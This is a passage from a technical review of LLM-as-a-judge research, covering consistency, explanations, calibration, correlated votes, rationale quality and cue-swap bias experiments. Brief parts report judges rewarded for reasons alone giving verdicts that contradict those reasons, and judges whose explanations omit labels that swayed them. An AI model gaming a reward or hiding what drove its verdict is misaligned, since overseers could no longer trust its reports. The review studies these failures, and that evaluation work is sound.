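On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without explanations, though mostly by a point or two. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six more consistent. The hard-set average rises only because of Qwen3-30B and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Without those two judges, it falls from 41.2% to 40.7%.

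The latest version of the SAGE paper concludes that on hard questions weaker judges become unstable without explanations, while top-tier judges stay stable or improve. The table only partly supports this. When both judges explained their verdicts, DeepSeek-V3, the paper's example of a top-tier judge, was less consistent than Qwen3-30B, its example of a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, also improved without explanations, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason privately, so they were not really verdict-only judges in either condition. This may be why the instruction affected Gemini-2.5-Pro so little.

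The contrast between the two sets is sharpest in mathematics. Without explanations, 12 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy mathematics questions, but nine became more consistent on hard ones. Ties may explain the reversal. If six similar solutions all reach the right result, a judge that calls every pair a tie has an IPI of 0. A judge that must explain each verdict may instead find a small difference to decide on, and a different one when the order changes. Counting the ties with and without explanations would test this.

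Judges can score well by calling ties, which also limits what SAGE can show about accuracy. Across the 13 judges, those with a higher TOV made more errors on the questions that have reference labels, but this is a comparison between models. It doesn't show that a prompt that lowers a judge's TOV also makes its verdicts more accurate.

Random variation between explanations seems to cause little of the inconsistency in SAGE. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes explanations much more varied, Qwen3-4B's IPI on the hard set stayed between 37.8% and 37.9%, and Qwen3-30B's stayed between 40.5% and 41.5%. Most of the conflicts must therefore come from the order of the answers. Explanations may still contribute, since a judge also writes a different explanation when the order changes.

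Human verdicts also conflicted often. When twenty graduate students judged 50 questions sampled from the two sets, their verdicts on the two orders conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. But a different student judged each order, so these figures measure disagreement between people, whereas IPI measures one judge's inconsistency.

### Keeping the criteria fixed

SAGE hypothesises that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, which it calls situational preference. A judge might favour one answer for its brevity, then favour another for its detail. Ordinary explanations can't prevent this, because the judge writes a new one for each pair and may choose new criteria each time.

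In a test of this idea, the judge wrote a rubric once per question and used it for every pair. IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so an IPI of 40% would fall to about 34%. A fixed rubric reduces the second term of the variance formula because every explanation starts from the same criteria. But those criteria can still be poor, as when a rubric rewards length and the judge consistently favours long answers.

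More private reasoning also helped. The consistency of gpt-oss-120b improved as its reasoning effort went from low to high.

The results for mathematics grading are similar. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested five models on two sets of competition problems with human grades, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting the judge reason freely before grading often made its grades less consistent and had no significant effect on its performance. Grades for an advanced proof can vary a lot because a judge may treat a gap as fatal in one run and miss it in another.

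With deliberately structured reasoning, judges agreed with human graders as well as they did without reasoning, and often better. The pattern was strongest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. This is a gain in accuracy, however, and a judge that agrees better with human graders on average can still give different grades from one run to the next.

The most dependable prompt in the paper, and one of the simplest, told the judge to compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. It ranked among the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models and came first on three. Debate and other multi-step procedures consistently did worse than simpler prompts. A reference answer gives every run the same standard, much as SAGE's rubric does.

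### Narrower score distributions

A judge that scores an answer assigns a probability to each possible score, but users normally see only the most likely score or a sampled one. The rest of the distribution matters when two answers are close. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 5 with probability 0.45, and gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 3 with probability 0.45. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the answers tie. But A's mean score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.45 and B's is 3.55, so the judge leans towards A. If the judge explains first and then puts all its probability on 4 for both answers, the means also tie and no longer show a preference for A.

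Narrowing can also make the preference clearer. If the explanation identifies a real fault in B, the judge may settle on 4 for A and 3 for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges without private reasoning, both with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points after one. Explanations also narrowed the distributions in every other condition for which the paper reports the spread.

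The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench, first with explanations and then without. In the first two columns of figures, the judge scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins. In the last column, the judge sees both answers and chooses one, and the researchers average its probabilities over both orders of the answers.

| Judge | Most likely score | Mean score | Choice between two answers |
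|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 | 88.6 → 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 | 74.2 → 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 | 63.9 → 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 | 69.7 → 48.8 |

When judges scored answers separately, removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points using the most likely score and 6.5 points using the mean of the score distribution. The three small judges gained most, while GPT-4o's accuracy using the mean rose by only 0.6 points. When judges chose between two answers, removing the explanation lowered the small judges' accuracy by between 5 and 21 points.

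The effect of explanations can depend more on the judging format than on the subject. On the mathematics and code in RewardBench's Reasoning category, removing explanations raised Llama's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% when it scored answers separately, but lowered it from 78.3% to 64.6% when it chose between them. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a judge than scoring them separately, so the reasoning helps a small model more than losing information from the distribution hurts it.

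The mean score is more accurate than the most likely score mainly because it breaks ties. Without explanations, Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean was higher for the right answer 69% of the time. A tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties accounts for 0.35 × (69 − 50) ≈ 6.7 of the 7.1 points between the two methods. A finer scale doesn't solve the problem of ties. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied slightly more often than on the 9-point scale, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%.

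Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from explanations to this narrowing, which they say occurs because a judge's score follows the reasoning it has already written. That explains why the mean loses more accuracy than the most likely score. But the small judges' most likely scores became about two points more accurate without explanations, so some of their explanations probably also led to worse scores.

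The experiment also measures only part of the uncertainty of a judge that explains first. The researchers generated each explanation by taking the most probable token at every step, then measured the spread of scores after it, which is the first term of the variance formula. The second term is how much the score varies from one explanation to another, and it can't be measured with a single explanation.

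Sampling several explanations and averaging the scores should restore some of the lost information. In the example, if A received a 5 after 45% of explanations and a 4 after the rest, its average over many runs would again be 4.45. On BiGGen Bench, though, averaging five explained scores brought GPT-4o's scores only slightly closer to human scores. Averaging also requires generating five explanations per answer, while a verdict-only judge produces its whole score distribution in one step. Reading that distribution requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the distribution is meaningful only if the judge would have begun its reply with a score.

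### Calibration with and without explanations

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of how good such probabilities are, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the judge gave to an outcome and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 0.20 if it always claims certainty and 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 if it always claims 80% confidence. Lower is better, but a judge can lower its score by being right more often as well as by being better calibrated.

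To calculate confidence from two score distributions, Wang and colleagues divide the mean difference between the scores by the sum of the mean absolute difference and the standard deviation of the difference. The result lies between −1 and 1. In the example with answers A and B, it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) ≈ 0.56, which corresponds to 78% confidence that A is better. Comparing only the most likely scores can produce only certainty or a tie, and here it produces a tie, or 50%.

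For judges that gave no explanation, using the mean of the score distribution improved the Brier score considerably, with no change to the judge or its prompt. On RewardBench, the score fell from 0.118 to 0.102 for GPT-4o and from 0.192 to 0.155 for Llama. On MT-Bench, where the label is the average of several human judgements, the equivalent measure fell from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama.

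The measured spreads also suggest that explanations make GPT-4o overconfident. When it explained before choosing between two RewardBench answers, the standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This implies that it put more than 99% of its probability on one option on average, but only about 88% of its verdicts were right. Without explanations, it was less certain, with an average standard deviation of 0.065, and slightly more accurate. Llama's average after explaining was 0.215, so the problem may not affect all judges equally.

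Sampling several explanations from an explain-first judge and counting how often each verdict results would give a better estimate of its confidence than its probability at the verdict token. Comparing the Brier scores of that estimate and of the same judge's verdict-only probabilities would show directly whether explaining improves calibration.

### Preference information missing from the verdict

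The probes in *Opening LLM Judges*, which read a judge's internal activations, recover much more preference information on some benchmarks than on others. The table compares the probes with the verdicts of the same 50 judges on eight sets of answer pairs, showing each method's average percentage agreement with human labels. The last column uses the paper's main probe type with the higher average accuracy of the two.

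| Benchmark | Verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 69.0 | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| JudgeBench | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 62.5 | 72.1 |

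The probes recover a lot on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar but almost nothing on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Averaging the verdict over both answer orders, which needs no labels or access to activations, achieves a third of the probes' average gain and does better than the probe on HH-RLHF. The probes also have no advantage on two other datasets in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

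Much of the information the probes recover is about surface features such as length. On LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9% accuracy, because the worse answers were written to look more impressive. Removing the influence of length and eight other surface features lowered the probe's accuracy to 68.6%. That is still above the 50.7% reached by a probe trained on shuffled labels, so some information about quality remained. Across the eight benchmarks, the gain from probing tended to be larger where length alone better predicted the human label (a rank correlation of 0.90).

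These judges probably gave verdicts without explanations, because the paper takes each verdict from the model's probabilities for the permitted verdict words at the point of decision, as one would for a verdict-only judge. The results therefore show what an immediate verdict leaves out, but not whether a written explanation would include it.

The two extremes still suggest where an explanation might help. On LLMBar, an explanation may be unnecessary because the judges' activations already separate the answers. On JudgeBench's technical questions, a probe can't find an answer the judge has not yet worked out, so extra reasoning could add information by doing the calculation. On HH-RLHF, noisy human labels may be the main limit.

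### Why repeated votes add little

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces variation between runs, but it doesn't remove an error that most runs share. In the tip example, where each run is right 78% of the time, a majority of five independent runs is right 92% of the time. On a harder question where each run is right 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16% of the time.

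How much majority voting improves accuracy across a whole benchmark depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time overall. If every item were equally difficult and every vote independent, a majority of five votes would be right 84% of the time. But if the judge were always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest, the majority would still be right only 70% of the time.

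A real judge's repeated votes on the same item tend to be right or wrong together. In jury experiments published in July 2026, Yang and colleagues sampled repeated verdicts at temperature 0.7 and measured ρ, the correlation between errors on the same item. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

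The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, gained about two points of accuracy from five votes. Five independent votes should have lowered its accuracy by about three points, because the judge starts below 50%. The small rise may be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 419 items. Across all the repeated-vote juries on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that took ρ into account.

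A standard formula, which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, apply to panels of different judges, expresses n correlated votes as an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, five votes equal 5 / 4.8 ≈ 1.04 independent votes in precision, and an unlimited number equals only 1/ρ ≈ 1.05. With ρ = 0.7, five votes equal about 1.3. The formula describes how precisely the votes estimate an average, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

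Sampled explanations could make repeated votes more useful, because a judge that reasons differently on each run may make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues used a single main prompt throughout, so their results don't show whether this happens. Testing it would require measuring ρ for the same judge with and without explanations. A lower ρ would help only if the individual verdicts remained about as accurate.

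Different judges also share errors, although less than repeated runs of one judge do. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges made from five open-weight models and two prompts. With one prompt, the judge chose between the answers; with the other, it scored each answer first. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges with different prompts shared errors as often as two with the same prompt.

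Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 92% for the average member. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a panel of frontier judges made the votes more independent, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

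SAGE's panels also helped only slightly. A panel of three strong judges had an IPI of 24.5% on the hard set, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Letting copies of a model debate had less predictable effects. Compared with verdict-only judging, debate raised Qwen3-4B's IPI on the hard set from 38.6% to 65.1% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 64.9% to 51.8%. Asking Qwen3-30B to explain its verdict lowered its IPI more than debate did, to 41.3%.

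Shared errors also make agreement a poor guide to confidence. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.08² = 0.64% of pairs, and a verdict they agree on is wrong less than 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8% of pairs, and a verdict they agree on is wrong about 5% of the time.

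Treating correlated votes as independent can also change the outcome of a comparison between two systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one RewardBench category and had the ten open-weight judges vote on each. A test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

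## Whether the explanation supports the verdict, and whether it is right

Coherence and accuracy can vary independently. In the tip question, where Answer A's $7.20 is right and Answer B's $7.80 is wrong, a judge's reply could take any of these forms:

| Explanation | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Right | "15% of 48 is 7.20, which A gives. A" |
| Coherent | Wrong | "15% of 48 is 7.80, which B gives. B" |
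| Incoherent | Right | "B has the correct figure. A" |
| Incoherent | Wrong | "15% of 48 is 7.20, which A gives. B" |
| Coherent, but the reason is a bad one | Right | "A is shorter. A" |

The reply in the last row passes checks of accuracy and coherence. Its reason is true but has nothing to do with the size of the tip, and a judge that relies on length will choose wrongly when the shorter answer is false. Finding this fault requires checking the reason itself.

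Suppose a judge's explanation contradicts its verdict in 4% of replies, and the verdict is wrong in three quarters of those. If there are only two possible verdicts, following the explanation instead corrects 3% of all replies and spoils 1%, which raises accuracy by two percentage points. It doesn't correct wrong verdicts that the explanation supports, which were far more common in PRIMEAPE.

### Measuring coherence

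In a blind reading, a person or a second model sees the explanation without the verdict and infers which verdict it supports. In an open audit, the auditor sees both and decides whether they are consistent. GPT-4o did this when it found contradictions in Jin and Chen's code reviews.

A blind reading is too easy when the explanation states its preference outright, and too hard when the explanation is so vague that it supports no verdict. An auditor that already knows the verdict may read support for it into a vague explanation. If the auditor also sees the answers, it may judge them itself. For example, it might reject "B is friendlier" as support for B because it thinks A is right, and the audit would then partly measure accuracy.

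The auditor's own mistakes matter most when incoherence is rare. Suppose 2% of a judge's explanations are incoherent, and the auditor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the coherent ones. It then flags 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.7% of all explanations, more than three times the true rate of incoherence, and nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. A gap of a few percentage points between two judges may then exist only because the auditor finds one judge's explanations harder to follow.

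### Coherent judges and useful judges

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) tested whether more coherent judges are also more useful for training other models. The judges checked answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. For each criterion, a judge wrote an explanation and gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The weighted total over the criteria became the reward for training a small model. Two judges (Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B), two trained models and two subjects made eight settings. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, audited the explanations with the answer and the criterion in view.

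The table shows the results of changing one feature of the judge's instructions. Accuracy is agreement with the combined labels of three larger models. The last column compares the trained models' scores on two test sets per setting.

| Change | Coherence | Accuracy | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating instead of true/false | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with Qwen, lower in all 4 with GPT-OSS | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
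| Explanation after the verdict instead of before | Higher in 7 of 8 | Best of three formats, including no explanation, in 5 of 8 | Better in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Much lower with Qwen, mixed with GPT-OSS | Lower in 7 of 8 | Worse in 10 of 16 |

True/false verdicts fitted their explanations better than ratings did, but training on ratings more often produced the better model, probably because ratings distinguish more answers. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight earn the same reward. With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of answer pairs tied, and ratings lowered this share in every setting. Some of the ratings' advantage could also come from the prompts, because the rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, while the true/false prompt lists the explanation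 first.

Putting the verdict before the explanation raised both coherence and usefulness for training. But verdict-first explanations probably fit better because the judge writes them to match a verdict it has already given, so high coherence is not evidence that the explanation guided the verdict. The training benefit also depended on the judge. With Qwen, verdict-first won all eight comparisons, while with GPT-OSS it won four, tied two and lost two. When Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, verdict-first was ahead on three of four test sets by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and behind on the fourth by 0.035.

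The audit is stricter on "true" verdicts than on "false" ones. It accepts a "true" verdict only if the explanation supports every part of the criterion, but it accepts a "false" verdict if the explanation identifies a single missing part. This can't explain why verdict-first judges scored higher than explain-first judges, because they returned "true" more often and so were held to the stricter standard more often. A bigger concern is that GPT-OSS-120B audited the explanations, supplied one of the three reference labels and graded the trained models. Any bias it has could affect all three columns of the table.

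### Correct explanations with wrong scores

Coherence is harder to define for a score than for a choice between two answers, because an explanation rarely implies a particular number. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models analyse each of 224 exam solutions by high-school students before scoring it with a rubric that assigns points to each step. The paper describes four cases in which Gemini 3 Pro gave a much higher score than the human expert did. In two of them, the model had correctly named the student's key error.

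In one of these cases, the student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove an inequality about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Gemini awarded full credit for two results it considered independent of the mistake, and partial credit for later steps because their logic would have been valid for the wrong function. Under the expert's rubric, work on the wrong function earned no credit.

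In the other case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before calling it geometric, then left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both faults and gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5. An auditor would probably call both explanations coherent, since each lists faults and deducts points for them. Both also describe the student's work correctly. The judge went wrong in how many points it deducted.

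In the remaining two cases, the explanation itself is wrong. One student wrote down the correct side lengths of a triangle without deriving them. Gemini gave 14 points on the grounds that mentioning the law of cosines "implies this step was performed", while the expert gave 9.

The experts' grading is strict but reproducible. When a second person graded 50 of the solutions with the same rubric, 82% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by two points or more. Gemini matched the expert on 37.7% of all solutions and was off by at least two points on 28.7%. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of these large disagreements by cause. In 26 the judge and the expert differed over how severely to penalize an error, in 20 over gaps in the logic, and in 18 over missing or unconventional steps. These counts don't show how often the judge had named the error.

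Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed below 40% exact agreement with the graders even when shown two graded solutions to the same problem. Two examples may be too few to convey a grading policy, or the judges may have weaknesses other than lacking the graders' sense of proportion. Asking Gemini to verify the solution before scoring raised its share of large errors to 34.8%.

### Finding the planted error

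Researchers can check a judge's explanation more directly if they know what is wrong with an answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, used GPT-4o to build 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. Each pair contains a correct answer and a version with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Seven judges wrote a short explanation and then chose an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each judge and classified 622 of the 700 (89%) as naming the planted error.

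An explanation passes this test only if it identifies the planted error. That is stricter than the paper's description of the test, which is whether the explanation supports the verdict. "Answer A is more accurate" fully supports a verdict for A but fails because it names no error. An explanation that finds a genuine fault other than the planted one also fails.

Some right verdicts without the right reason must be lucky guesses. Suppose a judge finds the planted error in a share s of pairs and picks at random in the rest. Its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)/2, and the share of its right verdicts that come from finding the error is

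s / a = (2a − 1) / a

The seven judges averaged about 93% accuracy on these pairs. At that accuracy, the formula gives 92% as the share of right verdicts that would come from finding the error, which is close to the observed 89%. Luck could therefore account for most of the right verdicts in which the judge didn't name the error. The share given by the formula falls quickly for weaker judges, to a third at 60% accuracy.

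On 245 harder pairs, which at least one judge had got wrong, the judges named the error in between 44% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of their right verdicts. These percentages seem to come from very small samples, such as 4 of 9 and 11 of 12, and the confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini runs from 25% to 100%, so they are too uncertain to rank the judges. Counting only right verdicts can also make a poor judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini named the error in 75% of its right verdicts, but only about 27% of its verdicts were right, so it gave the right verdict with the right reason on 20% of the harder pairs, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

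To check the evaluator, a person reread all 78 explanations it had rejected and 42 of those it had accepted. The person overturned ten rejections and no acceptances. Six of the ten concerned missing qualifications, where it is hard to tell whether an explanation has identified the omission. Correcting these ten raises the overall figure to 632 of 700, or 90%. Li and colleagues conclude that their figures are a lower bound. But finding no errors in 42 acceptances is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, or about 43 of the 622 accepted explanations. The person could also see the evaluator's decisions, which may have encouraged agreement.

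All the explanations come from the ordering that put the correct answer first. A judge that favours the first answer would get some of these verdicts right for that reason, and could still name the planted error in its explanation.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

Most preference data contains no planted errors, so researchers need another standard for the judge's reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the comments that human annotators wrote about their choices. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a set of expert preferences, with equal numbers from code, general conversation, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into separate points, kept specific criticisms that the answers supported, merged duplicates, and dropped vague or conflicting remarks. The researchers kept pairs with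 three to seven points, with an average of 4.4.

The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. A second model scores how fully the judge's reasons express each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason that only says an answer is illogical, without saying where, scores 0. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a single broad remark can't match several. With S as the highest total score that any such pairing achieves,

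rationale consistency = average of (S / number of human points)

In the paper's main example, a user asks for advertisements for "Tips" that tell people to play in advance, with a "count limit 100". The humans chose Answer B, and their reasons contain four points: Answer A leaves out the name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, though B leaves out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also choose B. o3 makes three of the four points and scores 75%, while o3-mini scores 0%. o3-mini praises B's emoji and clear labels, and notes that B describes its advertisements as "Under 100 Characters", but does not count the characters.

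The same difference appears across the whole dataset. o3 and o3-mini choose the human-preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matches Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but has much lower rationale consistency. Even the best of the 19 models reaches only about 0.4 on this measure. The paper calls high accuracy with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well to hide other aims, which the experiments don't test for.

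Using DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-235B to do the matching gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked in a similar order on a separate set of creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a correlation of 0.85).

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues then trained judges to give better reasons. Their reward is

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

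where R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale also depends on the order in which the judge lists its reasons:

R_rationale = Σₖ P(k) m(k) / number of human points

Here m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match. Then R_rationale is (1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16. Because of the multiplication, the reward is zero when the verdict is wrong, even if the reasons are good. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

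They trained two Qwen3 models with the combined reward and, for comparison, the same models with R_outcome alone. The table shows their accuracy on JudgeBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors and resist attractive style.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Combined | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
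| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Combined | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Training with the outcome reward alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 pairs fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, but rose to 0.37 with the combined reward. On creative writing, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17 with the outcome reward and rose only to 0.25 with the combined reward, so much of the improvement did not carry over to a new kind of text. The two methods earned almost the same reward for verdicts during training, so a developer who tracked only accuracy on the training data would not have noticed the decline.

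The share of the outcome-only judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other also rose, from 18% before training to 62%, whereas training with the combined reward cut it to almost zero. This difference is weaker evidence of careful comparison than it seems, because the human points contain only criticisms. Praise can seldom match one, so a judge has to criticise to earn the reward.

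The combined reward also produced a better judge for training other models. A chat model trained on its verdicts scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained on the outcome-only judge's verdicts. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Whether human reasons are the right standard

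The best evidence for using human reasons is the gain on JudgeBench, whose labels can be checked objectively. If annotators' reasons were arbitrary, learning to reproduce them should not help a judge recognise correct answers. But some of the gain may come from the combined reward being more fine-grained than the outcome reward. When all eight of the judge's sampled replies reach the right verdict, the outcome reward is 1 for each and the judge learns nothing, while the combined reward can still differ between replies. Ratings had the same advantage over true/false verdicts. Training a judge on equally detailed reasons from another model would show how much of the gain depends on the reasons being human.

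Rationale consistency measures how many of the human points a judge recovers, not how many of its reasons are correct. A true reason adds nothing to the score if no annotator wrote it down or if the checklist of human points leaves it out. In one example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, whose minister was actually called Douglas Hurd. An annotator mentioned this, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous when it compiled the checklist. When GPT-5 later acted as a judge, one of its reasons mentioned Douglas Hurd but matched none of the three remaining points.

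Some human points are also open to dispute. One point about the same pair is that an answer fails to refute the claim of hypnosis directly, although that answer explains that a minister's remark about being "mesmerized" was a metaphor. In the advertising example, "count limit 100" could mean words instead of characters. A judge that read it as words would have no reason to object to Answer A's length, but would lose a point for not objecting.

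The standard of matching people's reasons is clearest where people agree. For their creative-writing set, the researchers had three annotators judge each of 350 pairs and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. For the 41% they removed, it is not obvious whose reasons a judge should match. People may also justify a choice after making it, so a judge that gives the same reasons may not have decided the way they did.

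A human benchmark would make the scores easier to interpret. One annotator could list five reasons for each pair, and the researchers could score them against a checklist drawn from other annotators' comments. The best models' 40% would be close to human performance if people recovered about half of the points, but far below it if they recovered 90%. Even a perfect judge can't always reach 100%, because five reasons can match at most five of the seven points on the longest checklists.

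## Influences on the verdict that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can be coherent, and even true, without naming what decided the verdict. Suppose a judge in the tip example picks the $7.80 answer when a note says an expert wrote it, but picks the $7.20 answer when the note is attached to that one instead. Both times it explains that the answer it picked is clear and complete. Neither explanation mentions the note, so its influence shows only when moving it changes the verdict.

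### How a cue-swap experiment works

The experimenter takes a set of answer pairs and two labels, such as "Expert" and "Unknown". In the first run, the prompt attributes the first answer in each pair to an expert and the second to an unknown source. In the second run, the experimenter swaps the labels but keeps the answers and their order the same. The verdict shift rate measures how much the verdicts change between runs, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label.

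Here is a possible result for 100 pairs. Each row shows the judge's choice in the first run, and each column shows its choice in the second.

| | Second run: first answer | Second run: second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: first answer | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| First run: second answer | 7 | 31 | 38 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The verdict changed on 32 pairs, moving toward the "Expert" label on 25 and away from it on 7. A judge may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. If rerunning an identical prompt changes 14 verdicts out of 100, the labels account for only about 32 − 14 = 18 of the changes. Without this subtraction, an unstable judge would look biased even if it ignored the labels.

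Another way to remove random changes is to compare how often the judge chose the first answer in each run, which gives 62 − 44 = 18. Random changes go in both directions, so they tend to cancel. But real effects can cancel too, for instance if a judge favours experts on science questions and distrusts them on others.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) told judges, falsely, that most people favoured a wrong answer. The accuracy of R1-70b, a reasoning model, was 37% on mathematics questions with or without this claim, yet 52% of its answers changed. Many of these changes may have been random, because the model ran at temperature 0.7 and chose among ten options, so the result needs a baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Verdicts can vary even at temperature 0, since gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on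 22% of claims when it ran on another provider's servers.

The acknowledgment rate also needs a baseline. In the example, the label decides the verdict on about 18 pairs, so a perfectly faithful judge would mention the label in about 18% of its explanations.

### Labels that the judges never mentioned

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of judge biases, listed authoritative references, majority opinions, model names and identity markers among the things that may sway a verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) also checked whether the judges' explanations mentioned such influences. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of Reddit questions with long explanatory answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. People wrote all of these texts. The researchers labelled them as coming from a human,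 an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025.

The paper defines its verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change, but calculates it as the net difference described above. The table shows this difference in percentage points.

| Label favoured | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
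| Expert over unknown | 18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
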